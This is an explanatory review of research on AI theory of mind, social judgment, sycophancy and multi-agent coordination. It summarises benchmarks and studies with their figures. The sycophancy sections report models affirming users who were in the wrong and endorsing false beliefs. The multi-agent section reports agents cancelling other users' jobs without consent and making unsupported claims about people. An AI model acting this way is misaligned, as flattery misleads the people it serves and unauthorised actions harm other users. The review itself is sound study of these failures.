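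The record helped with some judgments much more than others. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 85.3 to 91.0 percent on questions about beliefs, but from 43.5 to 85.7 percent on questions about goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve on beliefs, while its accuracy on goals rose from 51.5 to 89.0 percent. On MuMa-ToM, however, GPT-4o also improved greatly on questions about beliefs, from 57.8 to 88.7 percent.

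The conclusion also depends on whether keeping track of what each person has witnessed counts as theory of mind. Yi and colleagues wrote the program's rules for when a person has seen an object or heard a remark. Working this out is arguably a large part of understanding what someone believes, and models failed to do it in the suitcase story. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o reasons well about beliefs once the program has established what each person has witnessed. A company that already logs who received which message could give its system that record, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long conversation.

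## Does a model that infers a belief also use it when it predicts and acts?

Many language models correctly state what a person knows but then predict that person's behavior, or choose their own actions, as if the person knew something else. This gap between stating and using beliefs is widest in tests that researchers built to expose it. At least one model, GPT-5, has used people's beliefs to choose its actions about as well as it answered questions about those beliefs.

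In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to it. Psychologists can usually test the first and assume the second, because people who expect a partner to do something take it into account when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this about a language model.

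A deployer depends mainly on the functional kind. A bank's chatbot, for example, has to tell a customer that her card is blocked if she doesn't know, but it is rarely asked whether she knows. Companies also don't usually retrain a model for each customer, so the model has to adapt during the conversation, using only the record of what has happened so far.

### Rock, paper, scissors

In the simplest experiment by Riemer and colleagues, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure functional theory of mind by the player's regret, which is the reward it misses by not giving the best response to this partner:

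$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward of a player who responds perfectly. Against a partner who always plays rock, paper wins every time, so $r_t^{*}$ is 1. A player who picks at random earns 0 on average, so their average regret is 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
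|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that tabulates past rounds | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, LLaMA-2 almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but still played little better than at random. Choosing all three moves equally often makes no sense against someone who has played rock dozens of times in a row, although it is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it.

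When the researchers told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24 per round. Its regret was 0.15 when they also stressed that it should maximize its reward, but the simple program did better without either kind of help.

The reasoning model showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly even though it was wrong about the partner's move more than a third of the time, so a model can act well without a good literal score. Against partners who reacted to its own moves, it did very well in one game and badly in two others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the mismatch between a model's verbal predictions and its actions the "knowing-doing gap".

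These models are old and the games are artificial. But the experiment shows that a model can do well on either ability without doing well on the other, so it isn't safe to treat one as a substitute for the other.

### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in everyday situations. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

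1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The second answer depends on the first, and the third depends on both. Gu and colleagues call the second and third questions "applied" theory of mind, though the model only answers questions about the story and does not act in it. The benchmark has 1,147 such stories from ten kinds of situation, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden flaws. Language models wrote the stories, and the team kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid in every respect.

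The original results, which the team later extended to newer models, look like this:

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

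Guessing would give 50 percent in every column, so GPT-4o's 15 percent reflects a consistent mistake. It called most of the actions unreasonable, apparently because it judged Mary by what the reader knows, as most 3-year-olds do with Maxi.

Reasoning models do better, but newer ones don't always outperform older ones. GPT-5 scored about 20 percentage points lower than the older o1-preview on both applied questions.

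Gu and colleagues also tried to close the gap with better prompts, using three older models without built-in reasoning. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 49.5 to 62.8 percent on behavior and from 15.3 to 39.2 percent on judgment. But step-by-step reasoning can still overlook what a person knows. In one example that GPT-4o still got wrong, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger without establishing whether the neighbor knew about the snake, and concluded that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and alert animal control.

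The most effective prompt repeated the first question together with the model's own answer. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.9 percent on behavior and 84.1 percent on judgment, while GPT-4o reached 82.8 percent on behavior but only 42.2 percent on judgment. The reminder helps, but someone has to know in advance which question matters, and in a real conversation nobody points out what the customer has missed.

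### Newer models and confident mistakes

The newest results on these stories are from October 2026, when *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks. Five of the models are decision models, which choose from a list of answers and give each one a probability instead of writing text. An assistant could use such a model for quick intermediate judgments, such as whether a customer has already seen a message. One of the five, Jev, had the highest average score of all 12.

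For the SimpleToM stories, Chung and colleagues combine the questions about behavior and judgment into one score:

| Model | What the person knows | Behavior and judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 87.2% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 90.2% | 55.4% |
| OpenJev-0.6B | 3.7% | 83.5% |

So the gap persists in some 2026 models, at least in cheap ones that do little or no reasoning. These figures don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They also aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they cover only 297 of the stories and the prompts differ. GPT-3.5 got 36.5 percent of the first questions right in the earlier study and 89.6 percent in this one.

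Results from OpenJev-0.6B, a very small model, expose a weakness of the benchmark. The model nearly always answered that the person knew the hidden fact, then usually predicted and judged the person's behavior as if they didn't. No coherent view of the person would produce both answers. SimpleToM has the same flaw as the faux pas test, because the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tends to say "no", or to judge any action involving mold or snakes unreasonable, will show a large gap whatever it understands about people. Wrong predictions are still errors, but they don't prove that the model inferred what Mary knew and then failed to use it. Stories in which the person does know the fact would help to distinguish that failure from a bias toward certain answers.

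Chung and colleagues tested Jev on 200 further SimpleToM stories, and it predicted behavior correctly 65.0 percent of the time. Adding the question about what the person knew, without an answer, raised this to 80.5 percent, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5 percent. However, adding the answer "no" every time also produced 88.5 percent, so the improvement doesn't show that Jev benefited from an inference about the particular person. If only some customers had read a notice, for example, "no" would be the wrong answer for those who had.

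A decision model's stated confidence isn't a dependable safeguard either. Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90 percent on about 47 percent of the SimpleToM questions, and 34.9 percent of those answers were wrong. On ToMATO, a benchmark built from conversations, it was that confident on the same share of questions, but only 1.8 percent of those answers were wrong. A rule that accepts every answer with that much confidence would work well on ToMATO but badly on SimpleToM. Chung and colleagues state that their results "do not justify autonomous consequential decisions about individuals".

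### Choosing the same word without talking

Stories with a hidden fact resemble the classic tests that models have seen in training. In July 2026, *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google) replaced the story with a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock.

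In each game, a model plays with a copy of itself, and each player has a profession. Both see the same four words in random order and win only if they pick the same one. In one game the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on what the players know about each other, and both always know who has been told what.

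If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", the only word that fits both trades. The tailor might prefer "fabric" and the surgeon "scalpel", but neither has a reason to expect the other to match that choice.

If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the expected word is "scalpel". The surgeon doesn't know that the partner is a tailor, so can't look for a word that suits them both. But the surgeon knows that the partner has been told the surgeon's profession, and can expect the partner to choose a surgical word. The tailor can work this out, and should choose "scalpel" too, not "fabric".

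If neither player knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", the one word unrelated to either profession. The tailor can't expect a stranger to think of fabric, and the surgeon can't expect one to think of scalpels.

Each of 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination of ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,260 games. The instructions told the model to answer directly, to think step by step first, or to think specifically about what the other player knew and would do.

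Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word almost every time, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in fewer than half of the games when both knew, and in about 20 to 30 percent when only one did. When only one knew, the informed player usually made the mistake. For example, a tailor who knew the other player was a surgeon chose "fabric" or "stitches", even though the surgeon had no reason to think of a tailor.

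When neither player knew, most models succeeded in 10 to 30 percent of games if the instructions told them to think about the other player. Without that guidance, they almost never succeeded, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. Both players tended to choose the word for their own profession, as if it would stand out to everyone.

Two players who choose at random will pick the same word in 25 percent of games, but both will pick the expected word in only $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14$, or about 6 percent. So a score of 20 to 30 percent is better than chance, but far too low to rely on.

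### Was the expected word the only rational choice?

The game rewards any match. If a player thinks the partner will choose word $w$ with probability $q(w)$, the best choice is the word with the highest $q(w)$. If both players expect "fabric", choosing "fabric" is rational for both. The same is true of the other three words, so players can't settle on one by logic alone and need a shared sense of which word stands out.

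The case for "scalpel" is fairly strong when only the tailor is informed, though "stitches" is also a surgical word. The case for "bicycle" is weaker, because "stitches" is linked to both "fabric" and "scalpel" and a player could reasonably see it as the center of the list. Two players could also win every game by always picking the first word in alphabetical order, without thinking about each other's professions. In the game with a carpenter and a pianist, they would then pick "crescendo" instead of the expected "water". Rocca and colleagues record such matches separately from the expected result.

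The team hasn't yet tested people to see which words actually stand out to them. It also hasn't independently checked how strongly people associate the words with the professions.

This matters more because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got the best score, also wrote the scenarios. Its associations probably fit the word lists better than those of other models. This advantage can't explain everything, since Gemini still struggled when neither player knew the other's profession. Gemini also graded the written reasoning, using ten examples that the researchers had annotated. Its grading doesn't affect the count of matching words, but it does affect the explanation of the failures, including the finding that some models tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

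The comparison also covers a narrow range of models. Twelve of the 14 are open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none comes from Anthropic or is a leading OpenAI model. Because every model played with a copy of itself, the results don't show how well Gemini would coordinate with a person, who may find different words obvious.

### Working together in a simulated house

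*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of actions longer than a single word, in a simulated household where two or more AI agents have to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which table an object belongs on, while only another can reach that table. The first agent has to realize that its partner doesn't know where the object belongs, and use one of its few messages to tell it.

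At the end of each task, the researchers ask the agents about one another's knowledge, such as whether a partner thinks the fridge is open, so they can compare the agents' answers with their actions on the same task. They also ran every task in advance with all private information revealed and discarded any that the agents still failed. This makes it less likely that the remaining failures happened because the agents couldn't find their way around the house.

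The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them in a "hard" set. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, while the seven models answered 45.0 percent of the belief questions correctly on average. That contrast exaggerates the gap, because it compares three successes in a row with average accuracy. The averages over single attempts are a fairer comparison:

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
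|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, the seven models completed about 5 percent of attempts on average. But on the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions. The way the hard set was made favors low completion. An AI agent wrote the tasks from examples, and earlier models had failed 90 percent of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80 percent for the standard set. This process selected for tasks that models fail to complete, not for questions they get wrong, and the models answered the questions better in the hard set than in the standard set.

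Timing also matters. An agent that learns a crucial fact too late can still answer a question about it at the end, so a correct answer doesn't mean the agent knew the fact when it needed to act.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the individual failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven cases, an agent held back information until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its own part but never made sure that a partner who needed to know about it had found out. One agent opened a fridge and told nobody, though others' work depended on it. Another, the only one that knew the right table, first messaged someone it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the partner it could reach. A customer-service system that issues a refund without telling the customer makes the same kind of mistake.

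### What a written score predicts

The most direct evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which paired each written question with a task in which the model has to act. The study reversed the Sally-Anne test, so the model has to cause Sally's mistaken belief by sending people in and out of rooms and moving things, without telling her anything. In the written version, the model reads a story in which these events have already happened and answers questions about who believes what.

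Six models did 600 tasks each, and 40 people did 15 each. GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of its tasks and was the only model to do better than the people. However, its success depended more on the setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, than the people's did. Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

For the 440 tasks that involve a false belief, the published counts give these percentages:

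| Model | Written version correct | Goal achieved by acting | Achieved when written version was correct | Achieved when written version was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

The four models had similar written scores, and the model with the lowest score was by far the best at acting. When a given model got the written version right, it was only 7 to 21 percentage points more likely to succeed at the matching task. Very low written scores were more informative about how a model would act. Two older Claude Haiku models answered 10 percent or less of the written versions correctly, and together they achieved only one goal in 880 attempts.

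Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may have made GPT-5 better at tasks that require action, though their data don't establish this. Their setting also makes the task easier, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and never act on their own. The human participants had passed two simple practice tasks and used a click-and-drag screen, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

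In this study, a poor written score was a good reason to expect a model to fail, but a high score didn't show which model would succeed. Leading models' near-perfect scores on standard false-belief stories are even less useful for choosing between them, since the scores hardly differ. A high score does show that a model can often produce the relevant fact about a person when a question calls for it. Whether the model will use that fact unprompted varies with the model, the instructions and the task. GPT-5, for example, did better than people at arranging what others believe, but misjudged 60 percent of the people in SimpleToM who had done something reasonable.

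## How good is AI judgment in everyday social situations?

AI models do better than most people on tests that describe a social problem and list possible responses. They also seem to write more tactful workplace emails than most people, at least when another AI model grades them. They do worse at telling people who ask for advice that they are in the wrong, and they often serve a group badly when each member has a separate AI agent. These failures matter more to a deployer than the test scores, because customers and employees don't supply a list of options and usually have a stake in the answer.

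### Choosing a response from a list

Employers use situational judgment tests to see how applicants would handle difficult moments at work. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave such a test to five chatbots and 276 people who had applied to become pilots. The test describes 12 situations in a team and lists four possible actions for each, from which the test-taker picks the best and the worst. Each right choice adds a point, and mistaking the worst action for the best (or the reverse) subtracts one, so scores run from −24 to 24. The correct answers come from 109 experts who had rated how effective each action would be.

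The applicants averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations higher, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini scored about the same as the applicants, at 14.5 and 13.9. The applicants were a demanding comparison group because they were well educated and wanted the job. The answer key wasn't public, so the chatbots can't have memorized it.

Even this short test shows how uneven the chatbots are. In one situation they found the best action 90 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the applicants. In another, 59 percent of the applicants found the best action, but none of the chatbots did in any of their ten attempts.

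*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) compares six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, with people on five tests. The models averaged 81 percent and people averaged 56 percent.

| What the test-taker has to choose | Models | People | Basis for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | Experts' judgment |
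| The emotion that a situation would cause | 78% | 60% | A theory of how people appraise events |
| The two emotions that someone felt | 85% | 67% | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion |
| Helpful thoughts about one's own problem at work | 86% | 56% | A list of helpful and harmful ways to cope |
| The best response to a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% | A theory of conflict management |

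The human scores come from earlier studies that mostly tested students. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the original tests, two of them in short versions, to 467 adults, who averaged 62 percent. The models' lead over typical adults is therefore probably smaller than 25 percentage points, though still large.

The test also accepts only the response that the theory recommends, even when reasonable people could disagree. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The options include listening until he calms down a bit, at the risk of being late, and canceling the meeting to have a coffee with him. Models are trained on a great deal of psychology, which helps them answer such questions but doesn't make them better at dealing with colleagues.

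Multiple choice also removes much of the difficulty. The question about the crying colleague describes him as "very sad and desperate", so the test-taker doesn't have to notice how he feels. Every question also includes a good response among its options. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that high scores on situational judgment tests predict helpful behavior in people, but that nobody knows whether they predict it in chatbots.

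In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested models on real-world social situations and found that superficial friendliness was a main source of errors. The models' social scores were also only weakly related to their academic scores.

### Writing the message

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and West, 2026) describes a game in which players work in a human resources department and write emails about awkward problems, such as criticizing someone's work without hurting morale or turning down a request without alienating a teammate. GPT-4o grades each email by criteria written for that situation. People passed 23.5 percent of the situations, while language models passed 48 to 54 percent. When a model rewrote people's emails, the results could be better than what people or models wrote alone.

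This is evidence that AI can help people find the right words, but the grader was itself a language model. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten models as graders and found that weaker models rated blunt emails higher, while stronger models rated subtle emails higher. The stronger models' ratings were also more alike, but they may reflect norms that differ from those of human readers. We don't know how the recipients would have reacted.

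### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Early research mostly measured whether models agreed with false statements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image.

Researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51 percent of the time. In another set of questions, they affirmed 47 percent of the harmful actions, which included putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

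In one of the Reddit cases, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

Comparing 51 percent with the human figure of zero exaggerates the difference, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the vote had gone against the poster. Some individual readers probably sided with the poster. On general advice questions, which the researchers didn't select for disapproval, people affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models still affirmed it much more often.

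Klem and Peters, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026), tested newer models with a method that depends less on Reddit's verdicts. They showed each model 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and asked only whether the writer was in the wrong. In one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. If a model tells both writers they were not in the wrong, it has contradicted itself, whichever of them was right.

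DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 43 percent of conflicts when the researchers used the consumer app, but in 82.3 percent when they used the programming interface for developers. Some of these answers may be defensible, since the model had to choose between "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong" and couldn't answer that nobody was to blame.

Across the study's four models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces, though DeepSeek's result was an exception. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the app. At that ratio, a model that gave such answers 20 percent of the time through the programming interface would give them about 65 percent of the time in the app. Most research uses the programming interface, so it may underestimate how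 much sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who received affirmation rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who only imagined being in a conflict. These effects did not depend on whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI.

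The experiment has no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot changing people's minds. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This weakens the case for immediate harm but doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured different attitudes and had found that people often take a neutral reply as approval.

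Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. These users rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and the sycophantic chatbot's users didn't spend less time with other people.

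Still, people like sycophantic advice. When 500 participants tried three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. Those who preferred a chatbot that challenged them more often mentioned objective advice. A company that judges its chatbot by customer ratings could therefore make its advice worse while its ratings improve.

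### Warmth and distress

Developers often train chatbots to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect on five models, from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing their content, then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories, with an error rate on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

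The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In an example from the researchers' web page on the warmth study, most models correct the myth that coughing stops a heart attack, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" and go along with the myth.

Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These cold versions were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, so the warmth, or something closely connected with it, probably caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A company that gave its support chatbot a friendlier personality could therefore miss the errors if it ran only the usual tests.

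The five models are now old, and leading developers use more elaborate training that may avoid the trade-off. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect.

The result for sad users is worrying because people in distress may need correction most. But a medical question with a sad sentence attached is very unlike a conversation with someone in crisis. A study by Kirgis and colleagues, described by Klem and Peters, came closer to such conversations by having a language model play users in 14 scenarios, some of them high-risk, for 20 turns each. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 for overt praise and sycophancy and GPT-5 averaged 0.78, on a scale where 3 is the most intense. This suggests that newer models flatter less, though a study of simulated users can't show how these conversations affect real people.

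People in distress face other risks besides flattery. Moore and colleagues, cited by Cheng and colleagues, concluded in 2025 that language models can't safely replace mental health providers because they express stigma and respond inappropriately. High scores on emotional intelligence tests don't show that the models are safe for this use, because a bad answer on those tests can't harm anyone.

### Three causes of bad judgment

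A model can give bad advice because it has misread the person, as the two models did when they missed the father's sarcasm about the flour-covered kitchen. More information about the person, such as their tone of voice, can help, and so can asking what they meant.

A model can also lack facts that only one side could supply. If the 15-year-old asks for advice, the model can't infer that the mother badly needed an evening out, however well it understands people. The remedy is to ask about the other side's view, or to give advice that depends on it ("if she rarely goes out, you may owe her an apology").

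A model can also read a person well but say what will please them instead of what is true. Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate this with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model recognizes the sadness and expresses sympathy, but then agrees that the Earth is flat. The original version, before it was trained to be warm, gives the right answer. Such a model needs training that rewards both accuracy and warmth, perhaps with examples of skilled therapists who disagree kindly.

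The wrong remedy can make things worse. A model that already wants to please may flatter more effectively if it learns more about the user's feelings. Training a model to push back won't tell it what the mother's evening was like, and may lead it to criticize people who did nothing wrong. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses this risk and therefore reports how often its models are too critical as well as how often they are sycophantic.

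The causes can also overlap. According to research described in *Social Priors* (2026), sycophancy often comes from an unstated assumption about the user, most commonly that the user wants validation. If the user wants an honest opinion, the flattery begins with a misreading of what they want. But correcting the assumption may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In the paper's own experiment with 300 requests for advice, one model was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation, yet it was no more sycophantic.

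A company also can't simply filter out reassuring phrases. "Don't blame yourself" is good advice for a child whose parents are divorcing but bad advice for a driver who caused an accident while texting. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues more generally that sycophancy often looks the same as politeness or empathy, so better detection can't settle which replies are acceptable. Someone first has to decide when reassurance is justified.

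### Cultures and languages

What counts as good social judgment depends partly on culture. A high score on Mittelstädt and colleagues' test shows agreement with Western experts. Cheng and colleagues recruited only participants in the United States, and Reddit voters don't represent all cultures either. A chatbot that suits American customers might seem too blunt or too indulgent elsewhere.

Language also affects the results. *SocialEval* (2025) tested people and models in Chinese and English:

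| Test-taker | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 72.0 |
| GLM-4 (a Chinese model) | 74.7 | 69.2 |

GLM-4 matched GPT-4o in Chinese but scored almost 3 points lower in English. A company that compared them only in English would have had no reason to expect them to be level in Chinese. The average person beat all three models in both languages, unlike in the tests with the pilot applicants and students. So whether AI outperforms people at social judgment depends on the test. These models are too old to show how current ones compare with people.

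Klem and Peters mention earlier studies that found that sycophancy differed between Arabic and English, and that models were especially sycophantic toward users they took to be Hispanic. An average over all users could hide such differences. Their own study included only one Chinese model, DeepSeek, so its unusual results aren't enough to show a cultural difference between China and the United States.

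### When each person has a separate agent

Social judgment becomes harder when people with different interests share something, such as a calendar or a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios to compare a single AI agent serving everyone with a setup in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

One setting is a fully booked clinic. When an urgent patient calls, an agent has to free a slot before a deadline by moving a routine appointment, then rebook the patient who lost it. The table shows how often both steps succeeded. In half of the scenarios, each patient explained everything in one call. In the other half, the facts that made the case urgent came out over two to five calls, sometimes from a family member.

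| Model | All facts in one call: single agent | All facts in one call: separate agents | Facts spread over calls: single agent | Facts spread over calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

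Separate agents did worse in every comparison, and for three of the models the gap was much larger when the facts were spread out. Missing facts explain only part of the gap. When Opus 5 failed to book a patient in time and the facts were spread out, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. The agent handling the patient had them in 57 percent, but often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Models also fail to act on what they know in theory-of-mind tests. Missing facts mattered more for Sonnet 5, because at least one agent had all the facts at some point in only 47 percent of such cases.

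Clear instructions solved most of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Across all clinic scenarios, the success rate of separate agents rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates were higher than those of the single agents, which did not have these instructions.

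In another setting, personal assistants arrange a meal or a trip for a group in which one user has a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed the group before the message arrived.

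A technical rule worked better here than putting one agent in charge of the order. When the system blocked orders until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of the cases it had previously failed. With one agent in charge, it did so in 47 percent, about the same as the 46 percent when the researchers just reran the same cases.

Some agents also acted against other people's interests. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the GPT and Qwen models canceled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, however, Opus 5's agents made unsupported claims about people in 58 percent of runs. Claude models judged which actions lacked consent and which claims were unsupported, and nobody checked their judgments against those of humans.

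The study doesn't compare AI agents with humans, so it doesn't show that they are worse at this than human assistants, who also miss messages and favor their own clients. Its main practical lesson is that a model that serves one person well may still serve a group badly. A single agent serving the whole group often does better, but it has to know everyone's private information, which people with conflicting interests may not accept.

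## Why do AI abilities arrive in a different order from a child's?

Infants recognize other people's goals before they can speak, but most children can't correctly answer questions about false beliefs until they are about four. Language models discuss beliefs fluently, yet leading models tested in 2026 made mistakes about what a person in a picture or short story could plainly see. No single explanation covers all of this, but two have the most support. One is that text contains a lot about beliefs and little about who can see what. The other is that a model can learn a fact about a person without reliably using it.

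Models do well at some things that children learn early. They judge intentions in ordinary pictures about as well as people do but are much worse at taking someone's viewpoint, so a good explanation has to separate these two abilities. The comparison with children is also loose, because a child gains one ability after another, whereas the "order" for AI comes from comparing successive models or one model's scores on different tests.

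### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained that natural selection has worked on the senses and movement for about a billion years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. As a result, the brain is much better at seeing than at mathematics, which is why seeing feels effortless and mathematics feels hard.

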